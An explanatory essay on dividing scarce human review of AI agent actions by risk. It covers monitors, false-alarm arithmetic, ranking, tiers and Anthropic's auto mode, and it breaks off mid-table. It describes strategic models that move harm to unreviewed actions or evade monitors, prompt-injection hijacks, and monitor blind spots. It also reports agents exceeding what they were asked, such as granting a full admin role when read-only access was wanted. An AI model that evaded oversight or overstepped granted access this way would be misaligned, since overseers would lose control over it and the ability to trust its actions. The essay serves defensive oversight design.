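# Allocating human review unevenly across AI actions by risk and context

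## What a review budget is and what equal review achieves

Organisations that run AI agents generally want people to check what the agents do, but the agents do far more than people can check. Allocating human review means deciding which actions a person will look at. Tax authorities face the same problem with returns, and customs officers face it with containers. The simplest approach is to treat every action alike. Other approaches review some actions more than others, depending on how much damage an action could do or the circumstances in which the agent takes it.

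### Agents, actions and the moment of review

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI company Anthropic of how people use its models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, adds that an agent works in a loop of planning a step, acting and observing the outcome. An action is one step by which the system affects something, such as running a command, sending a message or changing a permission. A trajectory is the full sequence of actions an agent takes on one task.

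Here, review means a person examining an action or a trajectory. The person can approve or reject an action before it takes effect, while the agent waits, or read the record afterwards. Only review beforehand can prevent harm outright. Later review may let people restore a deleted file or revoke a permission, but they cannot recall an e-mail that a customer has already read.

In practice people mix the two. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. They found that practitioners set limits in advance, watch the agent as it works, or check the result at the end, depending on the risk, the time available and how much they trust the tool. Habits also shift with experience. According to Anthropic, new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users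 with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

Checking an agent's finished work can't replace checking its actions, because a command can delete data, or a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code the agent hands over. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking at it closely.

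### Why review is scarce

The volume of actions explains much of this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions from developers who had agreed to share their logs. The sessions contain 229,000 requests typed by people and 2 million tool calls by agents, or about nine calls per request and 110 per session. Many of those calls only read or search files, but a developer who had to approve every call would still do little else. In 80 of the 290 reports covered by *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), users had let the agent proceed without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts a session.

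Reading trajectories afterwards means fewer decisions, but each takes longer. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026), human evaluators took 24 to 36 minutes to assess each customer-service conversation, or 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour working day. They were scoring a dozen qualities and tracing speech-recognition errors, so a reviewer looking only for harm would go faster. But other trajectories are much longer than a phone call. The failed search-agent runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Reading each run in full without guidance was too slow, so the annotators had a language model mark the likely trouble spots first.

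A review budget is the number of reviews, or hours of review, available in a period. It can't be just a percentage, because sending 5% of actions to a person produces five reviews a day for a team whose agents take 100 actions a day, and 5,000 for a team whose agents take 100,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise says that an escalation percentage, the share of actions sent to a human reviewer instead of being allowed to run, does not define an operating policy without the expected number of human cases.

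### Why most flags are false when harm is rare

Organisations that cannot read everything usually have software sort it first. A monitor is an automated system that gives actions or trajectories a risk score, a number for how likely they are to be harmful, and may block them or send them to a person. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, describes a typical arrangement for coding agents. Fixed rules score the clear cases from 0 to 100, a language model scores the doubtful ones, and any action at or above a chosen cutoff goes to a person.

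Two rates describe how well such an arrangement works. The monitor's false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions or trajectories that it flags. The human reviewer's catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops or reports, out of those he or she is shown. If the monitor flags 80% of harmful actions and the reviewer's catch rate is 80%, together they catch 64% of harmful actions.

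The usefulness of the flags also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all actions (or trajectories) that are harmful. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) worked through the consequences for monitors that look for agents taken over by an attacker's instructions. One of their detectors ranks a hijacked session above a harmless one 88% of the time. Suppose attackers hijack 20 sessions in every 1,000. The detector flags 77% of those, or about 15, but it also flags 19% of the 980 harmless sessions, or about 188. Reviewers receive about 203 flags, and roughly 12 are false for every one that is true.

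The general rule takes one line. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of harmful cases the monitor flags and *f* its false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are true = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

When *b* is small, harmless cases are so numerous that even a modest *f* produces many more false flags than correct ones. At a base rate of one in 1,000, 0.4% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

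Better monitors reduce the problem of false alarms but don't eliminate it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor that wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 from the company's staff and missed 17% of a set of 52 dangerous actions. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, that monitor would still raise nearly five false alarms for each true one.

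Published test results tend to hide this, because test sets contain far more harm than real traffic does. In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the samples. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own detector, whose flags were almost always right on a test set where 87% of runs had failed. With the false alarm rate held at 10%, 25% of its flags would be right if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be right if 1% failed. The share of true flags also depends on the kind of harmless traffic. For Abbasi and colleagues' detector, it fell from 11.7% to 3.9% at a 2% base rate when all the harmless sessions were hard to tell from attacks.

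Flags can be worth having even when most of them are false. In the example of 1,000 sessions, a reviewer who opens a flagged session has a 7.6% chance of finding a hijack, nearly four times the chance in a session picked at random. But at the pace of Singh and colleagues' evaluators, one person would need about 14 to 20 working days to review all 203 flagged sessions, so the organisation still has to decide which ones to open.

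### A thousand actions and a hundred reviews

A simple example helps to compare ways of deciding which actions to review. An organisation's agents take 1,000 actions a day, and its reviewers can carry out 100 reviews a day. Of the actions, 20 are irreversible and privileged, meaning they use rights that most users or agents lack, such as changing who has access to a system. Each of these causes a loss of 100 units if it is harmful. Another 180 actions reach outside the agent's own workspace, with a loss of 20 units each if harmful. The remaining 800 are reversible edits, with a loss of 5 units each if harmful, mostly from the effort of noticing and undoing them.

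The numbers are invented, but a small group of irreversible actions is realistic. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic classified 0.8% as irreversible, using one of its own models.

To keep the arithmetic simple, we start by assuming that every action is equally likely to be harmful, that review happens before an action takes effect, and that reviewers always recognise harm. Under equal review, every action has the same chance of being checked by a person, called its review probability. If 100 of 1,000 actions are chosen at random for review, that probability is 10%. The table uses a 1% base rate of harmful actions, which is probably high but gives round figures.

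| Kind of action | Actions a day | Loss if harmful | Expected loss a day without review | Average reviews a day | Expected loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged and irreversible | 20 | 100 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| Reaching outside the workspace | 180 | 20 | 36 | 18 | 3.6 |
| Reversible edits | 800 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | | 96 | 100 | 9.6 |

Equal review prevents 9.6 of the 96 units of expected loss, or 10%. This share does not depend on the mix of actions. If action *i* is harmful with probability *p*ᵢ and would then cause a loss of *L*ᵢ, the expected loss without review is the sum of all the *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ. Reviewing every action with the same probability *r* removes a fraction *r* of each term, and so of the total. An organisation whose agents only made edits would prevent 10% of its expected loss, and so would one whose agents only changed permissions. The result also holds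 when some actions are riskier than others, because random selection picks dangerous and safe actions in proportion to their numbers.

The share of expected harm that equal review prevents depends on the size of the budget and the skill of the reviewer. With a catch rate of 80% instead of 100%, that share drops from 10% to 8%. Perfect reviewers would have to read 500 actions a day to prevent half the expected harm.

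On average, 80 of the 100 reviews go to edits that somebody could have undone anyway. On about 12% of days, the draw misses all 20 privileged actions, so the organisation reviews none of the steps that could hurt it most.

Equal review is a useful benchmark because it needs no risk scores or theory of where harm will occur. The reviewed actions are also a fair sample of all actions, so the share that turns out harmful directly estimates the base rate of harm.

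### Three sources of harm

Whether uneven review improves on an equal 10% rate depends partly on why an agent does harm. Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: it may be overeager and go beyond what the user would approve, it may make an honest mistake about what an action affects, it may follow instructions someone planted in material it reads, or the model may be pursuing a goal of its own. For allocating review, the first two can be grouped as accidents, which leaves three sources of harm.

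Harmful actions by AI agents are usually accidents. In incidents Anthropic has logged, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. The chance of such an error does not depend on who is watching, so an overseer can learn from past accidents where future ones are likely and move reviews there without the accidents moving elsewhere in response.

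Outside manipulation differs from accidents because a person chooses the target. The attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message, and the agent carries them out with whatever permissions it has. The risk of an action therefore depends heavily on what the agent has just read. For example, sending a file is much riskier after the agent has opened a stranger's e-mail than in a session that has touched only the company's own documents. One hijack can also produce several harmful actions in a row, so harm is concentrated in particular trajectories. Risk scores are also less reliable than for accidents, because the monitor may read text the attacker wrote.

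The remaining source is a strategic model, an AI system that considers the likely pattern of review when choosing what to do. In the notation above, *p*ᵢ then depends on the review probability of action *i* instead of being fixed. If an allocation removes review from edits, the harm may then occur in edits. How often models behave this way in ordinary use is hard to say. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research lab Transluce that found severe evasion of monitors in 1.9% of the sessions in their collection, but a model can also evade a monitor as a clumsy way around an obstacle, without predicting human review.

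A reviewer looking at an attempt to delete a database may be unable to tell which of the three sources produced it, and should stop it in any case. The source matters more when an organisation decides which future actions to review, because each source calls for a different departure from equal review. The most direct departure is to rank actions by the harm a review would be expected to prevent, then review them in that order until the budget runs out. A coarser rule gives privileged and irreversible actions more review as a class, and deployed systems already sort actions into tiers along these lines. Where harm builds up over many innocuous steps, part of the budget can go to reviewing whole trajectories. An organisation can also review heavily in the first weeks of a deployment, while it knows little about the agent, and review less as evidence accumulates. Against a strategic model,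 it can select actions at random so that the model cannot predict which ones a person will check. All of these methods rely on reviewers who catch less as they tire, and all of them distort estimates of how often harm occurs unless the organisation corrects for this.

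## Ranking actions by the harm a review would prevent

To do better than the 10% that equal review achieves in the example, an organisation has to work out how much harm each review would prevent and prioritise the reviews that would prevent the most.

### What one review is worth

As before, letting action *i* run unreviewed costs *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ on average, the probability of harm times the loss. Let *s*ᵢ be the chance that a review prevents the loss, given that the action is harmful. With review, the expected loss falls to *p*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ)*L*ᵢ, so the review prevents *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ*s*ᵢ. Some reviews take much longer than others, so the last step is to divide by *c*ᵢ, the cost of the review in reviewer time:

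value of reviewing action *i* = *p*ᵢ × *L*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ / *c*ᵢ.

The probability of harm usually comes from a monitor's risk score. Someone has to check how often actions with a given score turn out to be harmful, because a score of 70 out of 100 does not mean a 70% chance of harm. Organisations mostly set the loss for each kind of action, based on how far damage could spread and how much of it they could undo. The chance that a review prevents the harm depends on how often the reviewer catches harmful actions and on whether the review comes before or after the action takes effect.

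The formula leaves out the harm reviewers do when they reject harmless actions. Where that harm is large, an organisation can subtract its expected value from the numerator.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives a related rule from a model in which each review has a fixed cost and each unreviewed action has an expected harm. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when the expected harm exceeds the cost of a review, and nothing otherwise. Under a fixed budget, an action's expected harm should instead be compared with the harm the same minutes of review could prevent elsewhere, which is why the ranking compares actions with one another. When errors spread because later unreviewed actions build on them, reviewing some actions can be worthwhile even if the average harm is below the cost of a review. For an agent whose expected harm per action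 is a third of that cost, the model recommends reviewing about a fifth of actions. In the ranking, *L*ᵢ should therefore include the damage that later actions would do by building on a bad one.

### Sorting and the knapsack problem

If all reviews take the same time, the organisation can prevent the most harm by ranking actions by how much harm a review would prevent, then reviewing them in order until the budget runs out. Swapping a reviewed action for an unreviewed one could not increase the total, because reviewing any of the remaining actions would prevent the same amount of harm or less.

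When reviews take different amounts of time, choosing which actions to review becomes a knapsack problem, in which someone must pick the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can hold. Here the weight is review time and the value is harm prevented. Ranking actions by harm prevented per minute can miss the best choice. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes left and two actions are waiting. Checking a message would take 10 minutes and prevent 12 units of expected harm, while checking a data migration would take 55 minutes and prevent 55 units. The message ranks first because checking it prevents 1.2 units per minute, compared with 1 for the migration. That leaves 50 minutes, which is too short to check the migration, so the reviewer prevents 12 units of expected harm instead of 55.

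This only happens when a single review takes up a large part of the budget. If reviewers could do part of a review and get a proportional part of the benefit, sorting by the ratio would be optimal. Since they can't, sorting wastes only the time left over when the next action doesn't fit. If no review takes more than 2% of the budget, sorting therefore prevents at least 98% of the harm that the best possible selection would prevent. Checks of single commands take minutes out of a budget of many hours, so sorting is fine for them. Long trajectories take longer to review. At the pace of Singh and colleagues' evaluators, one conversation can use 10% of a person's working day, and the guarantee drops to 90%.

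Actions also arrive through the day, so nobody has the full list to sort. The organisation can instead use past traffic to set a cutoff on review value that roughly the right number of actions will exceed.

### The example with ranked reviews

For now, we assume that every action still has a 1% chance of being harmful, reviewers always recognise harm, and all reviews take the same time. Actions then differ only in the loss they would cause if harmful, so those with the largest potential loss rank highest.

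| Kind of action | Actions a day | Harm prevented per review | Equal review: reviews | Equal review: harm prevented | Ranked review: reviews | Ranked review: harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged and irreversible | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Reaching outside the workspace | 180 | 0.2 | 18 | 3.6 | 80 | 16 |
| Reversible edits | 800 | 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | | 100 | 9.6 | 100 | 36 |

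Reviewing all 20 privileged actions and 80 of the 180 that reach outside the workspace prevents 36 of the 96 units of expected loss, or 37.5%. That is nearly four times what equal review prevents with the same staff. Preventing half the expected loss would take 160 ranked reviews a day, compared with 500 under equal review.

The tradeoff is that nobody ever reviews the edits, which account for 40 of the 96 units. This is sensible as long as the probabilities don't change, but they may change if the model is strategic.

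### When the order changes

If all actions were equally likely to be harmful, their ranking would depend only on the loss each could cause. In practice the probabilities differ, and a large enough difference reverses the order. An edit ranks equal to an action outside the workspace if it is four times as likely to be harmful, and equal to a privileged action if it is 20 times as likely.

Context can easily produce such differences. Suppose 50 of the 800 edits happen after the agent has opened a stranger's e-mail, and each has a 10% chance of being harmful. Reviewing one of them prevents 0.5 units of expected loss, more than reviewing an ordinary message to a customer. Total expected loss rises to 118.5 units. An organisation that still ranks by kind of action prevents 36 units, or 30%. One that also takes the e-mail into account reviews the 20 privileged actions, the 50 suspect edits and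 30 actions outside the workspace. It prevents 51 units, or 43%.

Privileged actions can also rank lower. If the agents change permissions only through a well-tested script, so that the chance of harm is 0.1%, each of those reviews prevents 0.1 units. The whole budget should then go to actions outside the workspace, which prevents 26% of the expected harm. Keeping the old order would prevent 23%, only three percentage points less. Privileged actions can also rank lower because they take longer to review. If a permission change takes ten times as long to check as a message, the budget covers either ten permission changes, preventing 10 units, or 100 messages, preventing 20.

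Errors in the risk score can reduce the harm prevented much more. If the probabilities are equal again but the monitor mistakes 5 of the 20 privileged actions for ordinary edits, the share of harm prevented drops from 37.5% to 33%, even though reviewers use the time saved to check actions further down the list. If the monitor also mistakes 5% of the edits for privileged actions, 40 nearly worthless reviews move to the top of the list and the share drops to 27%. If it mistakes 10% of the edits, the share drops to 21%. Edits are so common that overrating a few of them lowers the share more than missing a quarter of the most dangerous actions.

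Ranked review is twice as good as equal review even with the monitor that overrates 10% of edits. The choice between fixing the monitor and hiring reviewers then depends on which costs less for the same benefit. In the case where 5% of edits go to the top, fixing the monitor would achieve the same as 50 extra reviews a day. Theoretical work on social programmes suggests that organisations tend to overrate this kind of repair. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) finds that when a programme can reach only a small share of people, expanding it can bring larger gains than improving the predictions, even if the predictions explain very little. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) likewise concludes that prediction is not always the most important part of such a system.

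### High risk and low review value

Many queues rank actions by risk score alone, which treats losses, review times and the chance of prevention as the same for every action. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested what is lost by making that assumption. They studied which answers from AI assistants a person should check before users see them.

The researchers built 720 answers from two public datasets, one of financial questions about tables and text and the other of scientific claims with supporting evidence. Half the answers were correct, and they inserted five kinds of error into the other half: a wrong number, a reversed direction (such as a rise instead of a fall), an unsupported addition, an exaggerated scope or a wrong conclusion. The review budget was 20%, or 144 answers.

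Two queues used the same risk score, which measured how well an answer agreed with its source. One sorted by the score alone. The other multiplied the score by two weights based on the apparent kind of error, one for how easily someone could correct it from the evidence and one for how serious it was. A wrong number got 1.0 for ease of correction because the right one is in the table. An exaggerated scope got 0.09 because the evidence may show that a claim is too broad without showing what it should have been.

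Sorting by risk left 60.5% of the wrong answers unreviewed, and sorting by review value left 60.0%. Both queues consisted almost entirely of wrong answers, and 144 reviews can cover at most 40% of 360 wrong answers, so the two figures could hardly have differed. But the queues contained different errors. After the repairs that the evidence allowed, 88.1% of the errors remained under the risk ranking and 71.6% under the value ranking, or about 43 repaired errors against 102. Choosing answers at random left 91.1%, so on this measure the risk ranking was only slightly better than chance. The value ranking also did better when the researchers reduced the share of wrong answers to 5%, leaving 55.1% of errors against 63.2% for the risk ranking.

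Despite this gain, the unreviewed share rose from 0.549 to 0.668 when Park and colleagues weighted each error by its seriousness. Wrong conclusions counted as three times as serious as wrong numbers but only a fifth as easy to correct, so they came lower in the queue. Ranking an agent's actions this way would often be a mistake, because someone who stops a dangerous command before it runs doesn't need to know what the right command would have been. In that case, *s*ᵢ should reflect only whether the reviewer would recognise the danger. Ease of correction matters when people review actions after they have run.

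The size of the effect is also uncertain. The errors were artificial, the researchers set the ease-of-correction scores by hand, and the kind of error also largely determined whether a repair counted as possible. No human reviewers took part. When the researchers raised all the assumed scores by 0.2, the advantage disappeared (0.888 of errors remained, against 0.881). When they shifted the scores at random by up to 0.3, the value ranking still did better in 84% of trials. The experiment is good evidence that the queue rule can matter when the risk score stays the same, but an organisation can't use it to estimate how much its own reviewers would gain.

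### How fast returns diminish

Ranking puts the most valuable reviews first, so each addition to the review budget should prevent less harm than the one before. In the example, the first 20 reviews prevent 1 unit of harm each, the next 180 prevent 0.2 each and the remaining 800 prevent 0.05 each.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured a version of this curve in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, although for a different kind of error. People had compared pairs of AI systems on four criteria and then named an overall winner. A simple formula that weighted the criteria equally also picked winners, and in 487 of 26,710 cases (1.8%) it picked the system that the person had rejected. The researchers trained a statistical model on earlier comparisons to predict where the formula would be wrong, and ranked the cases by that prediction. Their table gives the share of the 487 errors that would reach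 a reviewer at each budget. The last column here follows from their figures.

| Share of cases reviewed | Share of errors reaching a reviewer | Errors per 100 additional reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 24 |
| 2% | 27% | 26 |
| 5% | 43% | 10 |
| 10% | 60% | 6 |
| 15% | 71% | 4 |
| 20% | 76% | 2 |

Reviewing the top-ranked 10% of cases finds six times as many errors as reviewing a random 10%. When the budget grows from 15% to 20%, each 100 extra reviews find about two errors, hardly more than the 1.8 that random review would find. At 20%, the unreviewed cases still contain nearly a quarter of the errors.

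These are errors sent to reviewers, who would miss some of them. Every error also counts the same, whereas some harmful actions do more damage than others. Pan and colleagues' model had the advantage of learning from about 400 known errors, and few organisations have a record of that many harmful actions. But an untrained rule that sent the closest calls to reviewers first still found 32% of the errors at a 10% review budget.

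### Evidence from factories and workplaces

In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) studied targeted and random inspections with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. They doubled the inspection rate for half of 960 industrial plants, on condition that the regulator assigned the extra inspections at random. According to the paper's supplement, the officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a report came from.

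Doubling the number of inspections improved compliance only slightly, probably because random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits the regulator chose itself. When it used its own judgement, the regulator inspected half the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants it expected to be dirtiest ten times. The researchers then fitted a model of the regulator's decisions to the data and used it to simulate both methods. In the simulations, inspections that the regulator targeted cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about pollution.

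*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) studied inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal agency for workplace safety. Every year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. When a local office could not inspect every workplace on its list, software chose at random which ones to inspect. This let the researchers compare chosen and unchosen workplaces across 16,141 listings from 2001 to 2010.

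Johnson, Levine and Toffel estimated that an OSHA inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Inspections could have prevented up to twice as many injuries if OSHA had sent inspectors to the workplaces where a machine-learning model predicted the largest reduction. Sending them where the model predicted the most injuries would have done nearly as well. OSHA was already targeting workplaces with bad records, but they point out in *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024) that a bad record does not guarantee that a workplace is among the most dangerous today.

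The effect of an inspection is less certain than these figures suggest. Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the research, reports in its summary, *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, that the analysis the researchers had specified in advance found a much smaller effect. Serious injuries fell by 3% at workplaces chosen for inspection, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance, and each inspection prevented about 0.8 injuries.

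None of these amounts carries over to AI agents, because an inspection works mainly by changing how a factory behaves afterwards. Reviewing an AI action stops that action, and affects later ones only if someone then changes the agent's permissions, instructions or training. The comparison between methods is more useful. In Gujarat, rough judgement based on poor information did far better than chance, which is encouraging for organisations with mediocre monitors. The American results suggest that an organisation can usually rank actions by expected loss, *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ, without first estimating how much each review would help. The exception is when reviewers are much better at judging some kinds of action than others, as with the wrong numbers and exaggerated claims in Park and colleagues' experiment.

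### When nobody can estimate the loss

Critics often object that the formula needs numbers nobody has, which is a serious problem for rare catastrophes. If an organisation's agents have made 100,000 edits without a catastrophe, the true chance per edit could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, at the 95% confidence level. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100,000 units, the expected loss per edit is between almost nothing and 3 units, so an edit could belong at the bottom of the ranking or well above the action now at the top.

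But choosing which actions to review only requires getting the order roughly right. The 20 privileged actions come first whether a harmful one does 100 units of harm or 100,000. The exact figure matters more for setting the size of the review budget. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) cites a related result by Casacuberta and Hardt, who found that learning a good allocation can take less data than estimating how much each case would benefit.

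In the running example, knowing the value of each review only to an order of magnitude preserves more than half of the improvement over equal review. Suppose the organisation's estimates are wrong by random factors, up to three times too high or too low. The 100 selected reviews still prevent 37.5% of expected harm, because no edit looks more valuable than the actions that deserve review. If the estimates can be ten times too high or too low, some edits displace privileged actions, and the share falls to about 28%. (Both calculations assume that the factors are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale.) If the organisation knows only that a harmful privileged action causes about 100 units of harm and any other harmful action about 10, it reviews the 20 privileged actions, picks the other 80 at random and prevents 27% of expected harm.

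These calculations assume that the errors for different actions are independent, so they partly cancel out. An organisation is more likely to misjudge a whole kind of action at once. The next table shows what happens if the true loss for one kind is ten times higher or lower than the organisation thinks, while the organisation still reviews 20 privileged actions and 80 actions outside the workspace.

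| True loss, compared with the estimate | Harm prevented by the mistaken ranking | Harm prevented by the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged actions: ten times higher | 78% | 78% |
| Privileged actions: ten times lower | 23% | 26% |
| Outside the workspace: ten times higher | 43% | 48% |
| Outside the workspace: ten times lower | 34% | 38% |
| Reversible edits: ten times higher | 8% | 13% |
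| Reversible edits: ten times lower | 60% | 60% |

In five of the six cases, the mistaken ranking does nearly as well as the correct one and much better than equal review. The exception is the case where edits are ten times as harmful as the organisation believes. Edits then account for most of the expected harm but nobody reviews them, so the ranking prevents less than the 10% of expected harm that equal review would prevent.

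The objection is therefore right about catastrophes that could come from a common action everybody considers minor. A more careful estimate won't help much if there are no past cases to base it on. An organisation can, however, repeat this test with its own figures, raising the loss for each common kind of action tenfold. If the ranking then does worse than equal review, actions of that kind should keep some chance of review however low they rank.

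## Giving privileged and irreversible actions more review

Few organisations estimate a loss for every action. Most sort actions into a few tiers and review the most dangerous tier more heavily. This is a coarse form of ranking, but in the running example it kept more than half of the improvement that finer ranking made over equal review. The hard part is deciding which actions belong in the top tier.

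### What gives an action its weight

The loss *L*ᵢ in the ranking formula depends heavily on how much of the harm people can undo. The harm that remains after they have undone all they can is the residual loss. Suppose an agent deletes a table of 10,000 customer records by mistake. If last night's backup contains 9,800 of them, the residual loss is 200 records plus the hours it takes to restore the rest. Without a backup, all 10,000 records are lost. An organisation can therefore lower an action's weight without using any review time, for example by having the agent copy the table first.

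Once an outsider has copied a file, a backup can't undo the disclosure, so even an action that only reads data can deserve a high tier. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tests software that decides which permissions an agent needs for a task. The paper puts reading a database in the top tier, where each wrongly granted permission counts triple. That one permission accounted for 34% of the weighted excess permissions granted by one of the models tested, so that model's result depends a good deal on which tier database reading is assigned to.

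Blast radius is the number of systems, people or records an action could affect if it goes wrong. The total loss is roughly the residual loss per item times the number of items. Anthropic graded flagged sessions on a scale from 0 to 10 that combines both factors, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Overwriting a scratch file in the local workspace scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

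Privilege matters partly because it increases the damage an action can do and partly because it makes later harm possible. In one incident at Anthropic, someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Granting that role destroys nothing, but whoever holds it can do almost anything afterwards, and any judgment of how serious the action is should take that into account.

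Whether the user authorised an action mainly affects the probability of harm, *p*ᵢ. A force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code repository, erases the same work whether or not the user asked for it, but a user who asked for it by name probably wanted it. In practice, authorisation can outweigh every other factor. In the tests for *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much freedom various defences leave to agents, Claude Code's auto mode allowed every tested call when the instruction came from the user.

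One reason not to let authorisation cancel the weight entirely is that users sometimes ask for things without understanding the consequences. Another is that they can't consent on behalf of colleagues or customers. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "soft" rules, which a user can lift by describing the exact action, and "hard" rules, which stay in force whatever the user says. One hard rule forbids sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

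### The same command in two settings

These weights depend on both the action and its setting, so the command alone often isn't enough to determine them. Most of the pairs below come from Anthropic's documentation, including *Permission modes*. The last comes from *Shall We Approve?* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026).

| Command | Routine | Serious | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push code to a repository | The repository is the team's own and private | The repository is public | Residual loss |
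| Discard uncommitted changes | There are none | They contain a day's work | Residual loss |
| Delete temporary files | One file, by its full name | Everything in a shared folder that matches a pattern | Blast radius |
| Cancel computing jobs | A job the agent started itself | Every job with a certain label, including other people's | Blast radius and authorisation |
| Force-push a branch | The user said "force-push this branch" | The user said "clean up the repo" | Authorisation |
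| Clean and rebuild a project | The build file deletes old build output | The build file deletes the source code and its history | Residual loss |

A monitor can sometimes look up the missing fact. Before a push, auto mode checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Claude Code checks for uncommitted work before running a command that would discard it, and passes the result to the monitor.

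The rebuild is harder to judge because the same command can be safe or harmful, depending on a file it calls. Wu, Chen and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool in the project deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. They paired each task with a version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. Their system, Caper, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no network access. It records which files changed and what connections the command attempted, then gives a short report to a language model, which decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state.

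With Caper, 7.8% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and the system blocked 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. When the same language model decided without the report, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless ones. Asking the model to predict the effects from the files reduced harm to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks. With auto mode, which the researchers ran with models from other companies, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, not much better than the 71.6% with no approval step.

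A person who sees only the command would have the same difficulty, so these results also support showing reviewers what a command did in a trial run. Trial runs work for changes inside the workspace, but an organisation can often reverse those anyway. An e-mail sent to a customer can't be taken back. A trial run can intercept the e-mail and show its content, but the consequences depend on the recipient. A tool can also behave differently the next time it runs, and neither test set included an attacker who tried to exploit this.

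### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode is among the best-documented systems that sort actions this way, and since August 2026 Anthropic has made it the default on most of its plans. According to the current documentation, Claude Code handles an action in these steps:

1. It applies the user's own rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require a person's approval. It sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost anything through, such as one that allows every Python command.
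2. It lets read-only tools run, with a few exceptions. It also lets the agent edit files in the project folder, apart from certain protected files, because developers can inspect and reverse such edits with version control.
3. It sends nearly everything else to a monitor, which Anthropic calls a classifier. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the machine. The monitor's first stage gives a single yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt.
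4. If the first stage objects, a second stage goes through the same material and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second stage also objects, the agent receives the refusal with a reason and can look for a safer way to do the task.
6. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and a person has to decide.

The monitor's default rules follow the weights described above. They cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, trusting unknown code or services, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the monitor to approve an action, and text planted by an attacker doesn't reach the monitor directly. The drawback, which Anthropic accepts, is that if the agent cancels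 job "abc123", the monitor can't determine whether the agent found that name in a list of the user's jobs or made it up.

People review very little under this design. False alarms alone would rarely cause a pause, because the monitor wrongly blocks only 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 actions, while the average session in Baumann and colleagues' collection had 110. A pause usually means that the agent keeps attempting something similar, either because it is persisting with a dangerous approach or because the monitor lacks some fact about the organisation. Anthropic considers the lack of context the usual cause.

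No person reviews a dangerous action that the monitor wrongly allows, however large the potential loss. An organisation that wants people to check every action of a certain kind has to write a rule for it, such as requiring approval for every push. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, even though auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did in the company's own experiment.

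### How often auto mode makes mistakes

Anthropic tested the monitor on three sets of actions, with and without the second stage.

| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from staff sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
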